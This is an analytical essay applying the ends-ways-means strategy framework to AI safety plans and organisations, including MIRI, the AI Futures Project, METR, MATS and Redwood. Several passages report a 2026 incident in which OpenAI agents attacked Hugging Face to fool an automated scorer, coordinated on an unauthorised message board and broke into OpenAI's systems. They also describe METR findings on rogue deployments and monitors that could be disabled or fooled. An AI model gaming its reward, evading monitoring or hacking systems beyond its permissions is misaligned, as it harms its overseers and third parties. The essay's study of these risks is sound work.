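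How much this matters depends on the risk of extinction without a deal. As Forethought explains, someone who already expects extinction with 99% probability loses little if a failed deal speeds things up. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a failed deal could be much worse than no deal.

The plan's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to let each country destroy the other's computing power without bombing its cities. Each country could disable the other's new chips, perhaps by withholding a code that the chips regularly need to keep working. The countries could also build data centres where the rival could easily seize them. In Kokotajlo's example, American data centres go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada.

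Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, raised an objection from Tom Davidson of Forethought. A country might let its rival cheat, because if it destroyed the rival's data centres it would lose its own in return, and by then its economy may depend on them. Kokotajlo admitted that this worries him, but answered that countries would hold back only if they judged the danger to be modest. They could judge wrongly, and he considers bad judgement by regulators the most likely way for the plan to fail.

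Davidson's alternative is to restrict new data centres and let algorithms improve. If the deal then broke down, the countries would need time to build more computing power. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable variant. He prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and spare computing power would make it practical to use safer but less efficient kinds of AI.

The critique on LessWrong finds that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes, a gap that matters before anyone destroys anything. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous and Chinese regulators consider safe. The president telephones Xi Jinping, and they bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it. The critique asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and argues that governments will hesitate to sign an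 agreement with no such procedure.

Kokotajlo responded that the team had debated how much structure to impose and that he would welcome a better proposal. He also said that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. He may be right about that, but the plan's success depends on banning the right things, and bargaining favors the side with more leverage, which may not be the side that is right about safety.

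The plan also raises a question of acceptability. According to the critique, it would allow about 100,000 top-end chips worldwide to serve consumers with a guarantee that nobody stores their conversations, while 100 billion would run without that guarantee. Governments could watch nearly everything in a world where most work and politics pass through AI. Kokotajlo said the plan would still work with a much larger share of private chips, so this problem seems fixable.

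The project puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even with the plan. Together, these figures give a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but defends it as the least bad option he knows. The estimates are rough, but most organisations don't publish such estimates at all.

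### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, requires much less trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. This analysis uses the paper's April 2025 version.

The end is national security in an age of superintelligence. The paper gives three ways to achieve it:

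- **Deterrence.** States threaten to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance through AI.
- **Nonproliferation.** Governments track chips and protect powerful models to keep both away from terrorists.
- **Competitiveness.** Governments build chip factories at home, adopt AI in their armed forces and write laws for AI agents.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the first part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence, whether or not the rival controls it. A state could therefore respond with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missile strikes on data centres, and if every state expects this, none will race to build superintelligence.

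In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates two claims that readers had confused, that states will behave this way and that they should. Delaney then breaks the first claim into steps, using a scenario where the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur, and estimates how likely each step is if the previous ones hold.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
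| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | 25% |

Delaney would count a six-month delay as success. That is less than the one or two years Amodei hopes to gain for alignment research, although Delaney thinks the delay could be much longer. A stable arrangement lasting years would also need verification, because each side would otherwise be tempted to break out of it first.

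China can deter only AI projects that it can detect. Today's largest training runs need huge data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. But a country could move its work underground or spread it over many sites. Delaney replies that either step would take a lot of time and money, and might let the other side catch up. MIRI's team worries that the visibility of AI projects could change in ways that are hard to predict.

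A threshold for attack is hard to set because AI research speeds up gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event that radar can detect. The country in the lead could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call setting thresholds and monitoring rivals "wicked" problems. Delaney collects counterarguments, partly from a published reply by Hendrycks and Khoja, that vague threats can still deter and that small attacks can show where the limits are. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it probably sends fewer than it would if nobody ever fired.

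Vagueness works less well when the two sides misread each other. American officials might mistake a final warning for a bluff, and Chinese officials might mistake a commercial data centre for a military project.

A cyberattack that corrupts a training run might pass without retaliation, but a missile strike on American soil might escalate to nuclear war. Fear of that war could stop China from attacking, and deterrence would then fail. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states communicate their escalation ladders clearly, put data centres far from cities and be somewhat transparent with each other. These measures would help, but they require enough cooperation to bring the plan closer to an arms-control agreement.

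Two of the plan's ways also conflict. As MIRI's team points out, deterrence needs security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival states spy on AI projects and sabotage them. Hendrycks's answer is to aim for security against terrorists without insisting on security against superpowers, but a company or government that fears Chinese theft has every reason to insist on it.

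Deterrence is better suited to stopping one country from dominating the others than to making AI safe. It might give researchers time, but it doesn't help them with alignment. MIRI's team rates the risk of losing control under this approach as medium and the risk of war as high. Critics who say that ends-ways-means ignores opponents would consider deterrence a hard case for the framework, because the main way in this plan is what an opponent might do.

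### When is relying on someone else a gap?

In all three plans, the organisation uses its own money, staff and reputation to gain influence, but someone else holds the means that would decide the outcome.

| Plan | The organisation's own means | Decisive means, held by states | Why states might act |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Researchers, publicity, draft treaties | Treaties, inspectors, force | They come to believe that AI could kill everyone |
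| Plan A | Forecasters, war games, a detailed scenario | Authority over companies, chips and data centres | They fear losing control, war or somebody else's dominance |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | The writers' standing and contacts | Spies, cyber weapons, missiles, export controls | They fear a rival's dominance |

Ordinary advocacy relies on others to act, and that isn't a fault in itself. A charity that campaigns for a seat-belt law cannot pass one, but it can point to a parliament with the power to do so, a burden that voters will accept, and other countries where such laws have saved lives.

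The test of imagining unlimited resources can mislead here. If MIRI had everything its plan calls for, including the full authority of the American and Chinese governments, the Halt would follow at once, and the plan would seem to have only a resource gap. A more useful test is to imagine that the organisation has unlimited amounts of what it could buy or hire, and then ask why a government would act. The plan is ordinary advocacy if there is a convincing answer, and has a mechanism gap if there isn't.

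By this test, *Superintelligence Strategy* has the smallest gap, because governments already fear their rivals and don't need to accept any theory about misaligned AI. However, if states will sabotage each other anyway, the paper adds little beyond advice on how to do it more safely. Plan A gives officials several reasons to act, so it can still work if they reject one. Plans that governments would accept more easily tend to offer less protection. MIRI's halt would limit AI the most, but it also needs governments to accept the most, because few fears other than misaligned AI would justify stopping for decades.

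MIRI and the AI Futures Project both expect events to help persuade governments. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready. This does happen, and it explains why a small nonprofit would spend a year on a scenario it thinks governments will probably not adopt.

Governments may not act in time. In about 100 war games run by Kokotajlo's team, the American and Chinese players quite often agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. A plan that depends on a crisis therefore needs one that frightens governments into changing policy but is mild enough to survive. Neither organisation can arrange such a crisis, though both can try to get governments to react to smaller warnings.

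Attention is easier to get than action. The AI Futures Project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, had millions of readers, including Vice President Vance. That readership is remarkable for a group of its size, but it is only an output.

A donor who can't decide between the plans could fund verification research. It would help enforce a halt or Plan A, and Delaney recommends it whether or not one favours deterrence. It is also one of the few ways an organisation can use its own means to contribute directly to something states would need.

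### What governments have done

The American government's published strategy, "Winning the Race", is closest to competitiveness, the third part of *Superintelligence Strategy*. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), the strategy moved from focusing mainly on restricting AI exports towards promoting American AI abroad. In January 2026, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) announced a hearing on the strategy to help prepare laws that would promote American innovation and leadership.

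The same strategy includes some nonproliferation. The law firm WSGR notes that the strategy calls for wider export controls on chipmaking components and for stricter enforcement. Kokotajlo thinks badly enforced controls are worse than none, because smuggling can leave even the Chinese government unsure where its chips are and therefore unable to prove it is keeping a deal.

The best evidence for the campaigners is how quickly the Trump administration changed its behaviour. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that the administration had gone from opposing all AI regulation to ordering a halt to a Claude model's deployment because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. He takes this as a sign that governments can act fast once they are alarmed.

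The order supports that point, but it provides little evidence about a treaty. Stopping one company's product is far easier for a government than slowing a whole industry, and the worry was about misuse, which *Superintelligence Strategy* and MIRI both cover. Plan A has also met domestic resistance from accelerationists, who, Semafor reports, want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

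Large public spending on verification would be a clearer sign that governments are moving towards a halt or Plan A. A government has little reason to pay for equipment that lets a rival inspect its data centres unless it is seriously considering a deal.

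## What does the framework find in research, evaluation and training organisations?

Most of what specialist AI safety organisations produce, including papers, audits and trained researchers, is an intermediate end because it makes people safer only if somebody else uses it. Verification tools, for example, make nobody safer until a government uses them. A reader therefore needs to find out who would use each output and why.

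### METR: evidence for other people's decisions

METR is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to see whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. As of December 2026, METR describes its mission on its website as publishing evidence about AI capabilities, risks and safeguards "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". Avoiding the mistakes is the final end, and the evidence is the intermediate end.

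METR says the world might make such mistakes because decision-makers don't see the danger coming, or because they see it but fail to coordinate. Good measurements help with the first problem but much less with the second. METR also hopes to help outsiders verify what developers are doing, which could make an agreement easier to trust, but somebody else would still have to negotiate it.

Money is probably not METR's main constraint. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits, lists 2025 revenue of $13.6 million and an operating budget of $8.2 million, a surplus of $5.4 million. METR's website names at least 25 technical staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier post that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree because AI companies were offering such high pay (Barnes, in *Quick takes*). At that time METR was open to donations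 from individual employees of AI companies. It now refuses them and takes no money from the companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models.

Access is the means that METR cannot buy. An older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, says that METR's future as an auditor depends partly on whether companies want to work with it and whether governments would rather do their own audits, neither of which METR controls.

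### What METR could see at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, and two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

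| | What the investigators had | What they did not have |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Related behaviour in training since May; the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| Questions | Seven, on what the agents did and why | Whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning; over 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
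| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents involved | The research model behind the other 95% |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of the work | The final say over non-public information |

OpenAI told the investigators that it had closed off access to the research model after the attack, even for its own researchers. In other ways, OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice after they pointed out problems with the data in their draft reports, and the number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300.

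Three people could not read all of that in six days. They used about $400,000 of free credits, largely to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the records, so one of the models under investigation did much of the analysis. METR says it cannot rule out that the model lied. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called this "laughably unacceptable" if models really are scheming together. That is a fair warning about future cases, but the team considered this work completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

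In a footnote to the report, the investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in next time. They write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their main conclusions. METR needs voluntary access to produce impartial evidence, which gives it a reason to be lenient with the companies it is judging. A legal right of access would remove much of this conflict of interest, but more money would not.

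### What followed from the findings

The investigation corrected a widespread belief that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal an answer key. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published a letter from several states to OpenAI that described the attack this way. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that believed the first account might lock up its answer keys, which would have done little to stop these agents.

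Evidence that the report changed a decision is harder to find. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says OpenAI has since improved its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions and strengthened the isolation of models during tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. But METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement excluded any judgement of the fixes. METR therefore can't tell the public whether OpenAI acted on its findings or whether the changes work.

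METR's report also can't account for what state governments did. The attorneys general wrote their letter three weeks before the report came out. California has passed SB 813, which sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems, but FastDemocracy's *SB 813* shows that a senator introduced the bill in February 2025, well over a year before the attack. The California State Senate describes the scheme as voluntary, so it may give evaluators official standing, but it doesn't require developers to grant them access.

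An earlier warning is a better test of METR's plan. In May 2026 METR published a Frontier Risk Report based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It also found that the companies' monitoring varied in quality and that someone could disable or fool it.

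About seven weeks later, OpenAI's agents began to coordinate on an unauthorised message board. According to Forlini, OpenAI didn't know the agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after it happened. METR's warning was accurate, but it didn't prevent an accident at one of the four companies METR had studied. This doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the report, because seven weeks is a short time to rebuild a monitoring system.

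Evaluators have gained more access since then. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, equipment and internal tools, while keeping the right to require redactions (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). The resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing the evidence might make the race worse, but the public has to trust many of METR's findings without seeing the evidence for them.

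METR's main way is also becoming harder to carry out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. METR may need more staff and better access every year to keep answering the same question.

The plan works best when the people who read a finding can also fix the problem. Earlier in 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic owns that software and has a strong incentive to repair it. The company would have to give up much more to act on a finding that a model is too dangerous to release.

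### MATS: researchers for other people's plans

MATS is a fellowship that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. It reports placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and its tenth cohort ran in summer 2026. Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program* describes a 12-week programme costing $27,000 per fellow. That figure dates from when MATS was smaller, but if it still holds, a cohort of 120 costs about $3.2 million.

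Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. MATS has almost one mentor for every fellow, so established researchers' time, which they could otherwise spend on their own work, is probably a scarcer means than applicants.

MATS has better data on its results than most organisations in the field. Longterm Wiki reports that 80% of its alumni work on alignment. A summary of an earlier survey, in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, gives more detail:

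- Among alumni who applied for jobs, 54% got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those accepted an offer. That is about 35% of the applicants.
- Some 68% of alumni had published alignment research, and 78% of those gave MATS at least part of the credit. That is about 53% of all alumni.

These figures can be consistent with the 80%, because people can work on alignment without having applied for a job, for example as students or on a grant. In its analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 replies, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and that respondents' views of what MATS did for them are subjective.

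MATS could get a better estimate of the fellowship's effect from its latest cohort, the first for which it reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving the choice to each research stream. If the reviewers scored everyone on a common scale, MATS could compare the applicants who just got in with those who just missed. The two groups should be about equally able, so if their careers differed after three years, the difference would mostly be due to the fellowship.

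Even a perfect study of careers would not show whether having more researchers reduces the danger. MATS alumni work at organisations with conflicting plans, including Anthropic, MIRI and the AI Futures Project, so some graduates are probably working against others. A training body can reasonably decline to choose between its graduates' employers, but its contribution to the final end then depends on which employers' plans are right.

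### Methods that developers have to adopt

Independent technical groups face a similar problem with their methods. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation at OpenAI, works on AI control, which means finding ways to use an AI system safely even if it is misaligned and trying to get around its overseers. Only developers run the most capable systems, so only they can put these methods into practice. Google DeepMind's plan to monitor its models like employees who might be spies rests on the same idea, which is some sign that developers will adopt them. Developers will find control harder to accept when it slows down a profitable product, and it is not yet clear whether they will keep using it then.

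Ought, a nonprofit research lab, published such a plan in 2022, a theory of change for Elicit, the AI research assistant it was building. It expected Elicit to help people, including AI safety researchers, reason better and so make better decisions about AI. It also expected Elicit to show that developers could build useful systems by supervising the steps of an AI's reasoning instead of rewarding whatever produced good results. Ought thought supervising the steps would be safer, because a system that learns only from results may find ways of getting them that nobody wanted.

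In September 2023 Elicit left the nonprofit and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a social goal as well as profit. It still sells a research assistant, mainly for reviewing scientific literature. The product has survived and found customers, which most nonprofit research projects don't do.

The second part of the plan depended on the largest developers following Ought's approach. They later made big gains by rewarding correct final results, which is close to what Ought had hoped to prevent. Forlini describes the July attack as an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by a method its trainers never intended. Ought was right to worry about this, but that did not give OpenAI or anyone else a reason to copy its approach. A reader in 2022 could have spotted the mechanism gap by asking what a large company would do if the less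 safe method worked better.

### Did field-building help the companies it feared?

Field-building means training researchers, funding laboratories and publicising the danger. The sharpest criticism of it is Ben Landau-Taylor's 2025 *Palladium* essay "The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers", which argues that people who feared advanced AI helped to create the companies now building it.

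Landau-Taylor's first example is DeepMind. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the institute that became MIRI, and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, a leading funder of AI safety, was another important early investor. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker concerned about AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake with governments. If campaigners convince the US government that AI will decide the future, he expects it to fund military AI instead of stopping AI development.

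Later critics focus on how close safety researchers remain to frontier developers. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from these companies, and that safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have close friends or partners who work at them. It also describes "safety-washing", in which a company warns of catastrophe and then cites its own safety research as a reason to let it build the technology first. Safety researchers then lend the company prestige even if their research is excellent. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes a similar charge against effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the field's funding.

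Defenders reply that Landau-Taylor largely ignores technical research, which many of them see as the main reason to buy time, because research accumulates even if institutions are no wiser in ten years. They also deny that most AI policy groups are trying to stop AI. Many of these groups want more openness from companies or more money for safety research, which would be useful at any pace of development.

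Another possible reply, that the companies would have found the talent anyway, applies to safety staff as well as capabilities staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 trained researchers join AI companies, 70 to work on safety and 30 to make models more capable. If the companies could have filled 90% of both kinds of job equally well without them, field-building added 7 safety researchers and 3 capabilities researchers. This reduces the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

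The reply works better if safety researchers are harder to replace than capabilities researchers. If companies could have filled 95% of the capabilities jobs anyway but only 60% of the safety jobs, field-building added 28 safety researchers and 1.5 capabilities researchers. This may be roughly true today, when a rich company can hire almost any engineer it wants, but it probably wasn't in 2010, when few investors would have considered a company that hoped to build human-level AI. Landau-Taylor's criticism is therefore strongest for the early investments and introductions, and weaker for a programme such as MATS now. Nobody knows the real percentages, though MATS could count how many of its alumni end up in each kind of job.

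A programme can meet its target for trained researchers while some of them speed up the work it was meant to make safe. The Joint Chiefs would call such effects a risk from the strategy, and a table of ends, ways and means has no natural place for them.

### The portfolio defence

A specialist can answer that no organisation has to do everything. A hospital laboratory doesn't treat patients, but it has no mechanism gap because a doctor acts on its results. METR may be right not to campaign for laws, because an evaluator that also campaigned for a ban would be less believable, and companies might stop giving it access.

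I find no fault with that division of labour in principle, but it only works if another organisation's plan picks up the product.

 

METR prototyped the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as measured capabilities rise, and many developers adopted policies based on it. Under such a policy, a test result triggers an action the company has promised in advance. After Anthropic dropped its central pledge to hold back training in February 2026, less depended on METR's measurements, though they were as good as before.

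A portfolio also protects a donor only if its parts fail for different reasons, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Transformer describes a tight circle of donors, many of them connected to effective altruism. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers in this circle can settle on the same few ideas. Dan Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, research into what happens inside models, "misguided". If he is right, dozens of apparently separate projects rest on the same mistake.

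The closeness has advantages too, because people who know each other can share results in a day. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. But sharing results quickly among researchers doesn't show that anyone outside the circle uses them.

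The evidence for that would have to come from the users:

| Product | Who has to use it | Evidence that they do |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a new model | The developer's executives | A promise, made before the test, about which results would delay release; a record of releases delayed |
| Incident investigation | The developer's security staff; regulators | A public reply to each finding; a later check by the investigators |
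| Trained researcher | Employers | Better results than applicants who narrowly missed a place; research that other people rely on |
| Safety method | Developers | A list of the models that run under it, and what it costs them |

Funders are best placed to collect this evidence, because they pay for several of the parts and can ask awkward questions without losing access to anyone's models. Before renewing a grant for evaluations, a funder could ask the developers which decisions the last round changed. A developer might answer only in confidence, but if nobody there can name a decision, the funder should look for a different user or a different way.

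## What do strategists say the framework leaves out?

A funder who asks developers which decisions an evaluation changed is asking about cause and effect. Jeffrey Meiser, a political scientist who used to teach at the National Defense University, argues in *Ends+Ways+Means=(Bad) Strategy* that ends-ways-means draws attention away from that question (Meiser, 2016). The article appeared in *Parameters*, the Army War College's journal. Meiser recalls in *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness* that former colleagues compared it to *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a bomb-making manual (Meiser, 2024). Other critics think it is a worse fault that the framework leaves out the opponent.

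### Matching resources to goals

Meiser grants that the formula once had the good purpose of stopping planners from choosing goals they lacked the means to achieve. He complains that planners now check whether they have enough troops for the job and, if they do, consider the strategy finished without explaining why the troops would produce the result. He calls this means-based planning and says it has the effect of "neutering the ways". He would define a strategy as a theory of success, an explanation of how and why certain actions will cause the desired outcome.

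Lukas Milevski, who teaches strategy at Leiden University, gives one reason for this in *Western strategy's two logics* (Milevski, 2019). A planner can describe the ways in great detail, or can just write a phrase like "Shock and Awe". Experienced officers may know what that phrase stands for. AI safety has similar phrases, such as "race to the top" and "raising awareness", but people in the field have much less shared experience to give them meaning.

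Meiser and Nath, in *The Strategy Delusion* (2018), test a published strategy in three steps. They identify its theory of success, check whether the goal, the actions and the causal link are clear, and compare the theory with what scholars already know. When they applied this test to the US National Security Strategy of 2017, they found no explicit theory, so they inferred one, that military superiority causes national security. They asked why more strength would help if the United States, already the strongest military power, was losing a global competition anyway. Scholars also disagree about whether overwhelming power makes a country safer or frightens other countries into uniting against it.

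The same questions apply to Anthropic's race to the top. If rivals won't accept expensive precautions now, when Anthropic is at or near the front, someone has to explain why a longer lead would change their minds. Comparing the strategy with existing knowledge is harder than it was for Meiser and Nath, because there is very little evidence about what makes one AI company copy another's expensive precautions.

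Frank Hoffman of the National Defense University agrees with much of this. In *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, Hoffman (2020) thinks the central question is "How and why does this work?" He wants every strategy to state its causal hypothesis openly, so that people can argue about it before anyone acts on it, and he admits that his own earlier list of the elements of strategy left causation out. But he thinks Meiser overcorrects. In his view, a strategy that covers only ways is as faulty as one that covers only means, because somebody still has to find the resources. He thinks abandoning the ends-ways-means framework would only make strategists less disciplined.

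In spring 2017 *Parameters* printed a debate about Meiser's article between Meiser and Gregory Miller, Chris Rogers, Francis Park and William Owen. Hoffman credits Park with pointing out that strategists also need to analyse costs and risks. This matters for AI safety because a theory of success can be correct and still describe an intolerable plan. For example, a company might well succeed by using its AI to disable everyone else's.

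In *Wrong and Useful*, Jacqueline Whitt (2017) defends the framework against Meiser by arguing that separating ends, ways and means is how a strategist notices that a causal mechanism is missing. She says people who don't separate them end up listing desirable outcomes and resources with nothing to connect the two, which is her criticism of recent National Security Strategies. She adds that the definitions critics prefer still contain the framework's elements. For example, the political scientist Barry Posen defines grand strategy as a state's theory about how to produce security for itself, where security is an end and "how to produce" it is a way.

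Whitt and Meiser find the same fault in the same kind of document but disagree about how to fix it. Whitt seems right that the framework can expose a missing mechanism, but only if the user insists on an explanation in the "ways" column, which Lykke's equation doesn't require.

The objection also applies less to evaluating AI safety strategies than to Pentagon planning. A theory of change already tries to provide a theory of success, but it is often vague about means. The preoccupation with resources that Meiser dislikes in military planning is therefore useful here.

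### Theories of the challenge and of failure

By 2024, people had told Meiser that "theory of success" was itself becoming a meaningless buzzword. He responded with a fuller method that adds a theory of the challenge and a theory of failure.

The theory of the challenge explains what causes the problem and what harm it does. Meiser starts there because he finds that goals are usually vague until somebody connects them to a real problem. Lykke's scheme has no place for this diagnosis, which is a serious omission in AI safety. Almost any organisation in the field could write "avoid catastrophe" in the "ends" column, even though one may fear an AI that nobody controls and another may fear an AI that a hostile government controls.

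After diagramming the causes and effects, a strategist can look for places to intervene. Meiser gives an example of each, and AI safety has rough equivalents if the challenge is a powerful AI system with unintended goals.

| Where to intervene | Meiser's example | Equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Marshall Plan aid, to relieve the poverty that made communism attractive | Reducing the rivalry between companies and between states |
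| Proximate cause | Restricting the trade that helped China to industrialise | Limiting the computing power available for training |
| The challenge itself | Social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic | Better alignment training |
| Harmful effects | Drone strikes on groups such as al-Qaeda | Detecting and shutting down AI agents that escape |
| A link in the chain | Cutting local jihadist groups off from their international support | AI control of misaligned systems |

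Meiser says root causes are the hardest to change but that changing them has the largest effects, and he offers the invasion of Iraq as a warning to anyone tempted to try. AI safety seems to face a similar trade-off. Ending the rivalry between the United States and China would help more than improving monitoring at one company, but a company knows how to start improving its monitoring.

A theory of failure describes how a plan could go wrong, either because an action has less effect than expected or because it causes something else. The Biden administration assumed that leaving Afghanistan quickly would not immediately destabilise the country. Meiser argues that if officials had written down the opposite theory, that a quick withdrawal would make the Afghan forces collapse, they might have seen that it was at least as likely. They could also have planned a response.

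One theory of failure for Anthropic's race to the top is that rivals copy the company's speed and ignore its precautions. Anthropic could say now what it would do if, for example, no rival had delayed a release for safety reasons within two years. Few AI safety plans include anything like this, though it takes almost no effort to write.

Meiser goes further and says the real source of risk is "almost always" a misunderstanding of causal effects. He accepts that resources sometimes run short but thinks strategists should concentrate on causes. OpenAI's Superalignment team is a counterexample, because it reportedly ran short of computing power before anyone could test its theory. Meiser could reply that the team misjudged what a public pledge would cause executives to do. But if every shortage counts as a mistake about causes, no case could disprove his claim, and funders still have no reason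 to stop checking the budget.

### The missing opponent

Milevski argues that war is both instrumental, because people use force for a purpose, and adversarial, because somebody is trying to stop them. He thinks ends-ways-means handles the instrumental side better than game theory does, but it addresses the adversarial side only through the idea of risk, which it doesn't connect to what an enemy might do. A strategist who thinks only instrumentally can choose a plausible tool without knowing whether it will work. Milevski quotes Antulio Echevarria, a War College scholar, who says that a competitive environment with an adversary calls for a strategy, and that otherwise a plan is enough. By that standard, Lykke's framework is a model of planning rather than strategy.

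The hypothetical audit charity, which can audit 16 of 24 models a year, shows how much this can matter. If one of the 24 is dangerous and the charity chooses models at random, it has a 67% chance of auditing the dangerous one. If developers choose which models to submit, and the dangerous model's developer suspects a problem and withholds the model, the chance is zero. The charity has the same end, way and staff in both cases, and hiring more auditors would not raise the chance in the second.

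A defender of the framework could fairly answer that access is one of the means and that the table should show who controls it. The reader would then see that the charity is vulnerable, but not which models a developer would hold back. To work that out, the reader has to consider what the developer wants and what it expects the charity to do.

Another difficulty is that a lobbying campaign's opponents often react to its success. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes out of 100 and a campaign group has enough staff and money to win exactly 51. An industry that ignored the bill at first may spend heavily once it looks likely to pass, and if it wins back two votes, the bill fails with 49. Iain King, a former British embassy official, makes the military version of this argument for the Modern War Institute. He writes that defence based on "just enough" will not deter a motivated enemy, and that one extra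 unit can turn a defeat into a narrow victory. A feasibility test that compares a campaign's budget with the cost of persuading indifferent legislators will therefore be too optimistic.

The AI itself may also respond. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to fool their scorer. A test designed for a passive system may fail on one that can recognise when it is being tested. Technical safety research needs a strategy if the models work against it. Otherwise it resembles engineering, which needs only a plan in Echevarria's sense.

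Technological change can undermine a strategy much as an opponent can, even when nobody intends it to. A treaty might cap training at one-sixteenth of the computing power that a dangerous system now needs. If better algorithms halved that need every year, the cap would stop protecting anyone after four years. The cap would also give developers a strong reason to look for better algorithms, so part of the change would be a response to the treaty.

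Milevski's emphasis on adversaries doesn't fit all of AI safety. Rival developers compete for customers but share an interest in staying alive, and the American and Chinese governments share that interest despite their rivalry. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work Milevski discusses, treated most conflicts as bargaining, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Bargaining describes a slowdown among AI companies better than fighting does, but the ends-ways-means framework leaves out both.

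### When a worse opponent saves you

Elkus (2014) argues in *Beyond Strategy as a Means to an End* that strategy is relational, so a strategist can balance ends, ways and means catastrophically badly and still survive because the opponent has done even worse. A well-balanced strategy can also lose to a better one. If so, nobody can judge a strategy by its own balance alone.

This is true of a contest between a campaign group and an industry lobby. A group with three staff and a muddled plan might get its law passed because the lobby's representatives behaved arrogantly at a hearing.

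A general benefits from an incompetent enemy, but in a race to build AI, an incompetent rival could cause the catastrophe everyone was trying to avoid, and careful developers may die in it too. A safety-minded company therefore can't rely on being better organised than its competitors. It also needs them to be competent, at least about safety, so a strategy that weakens them or makes them hurry could defeat its own purpose.

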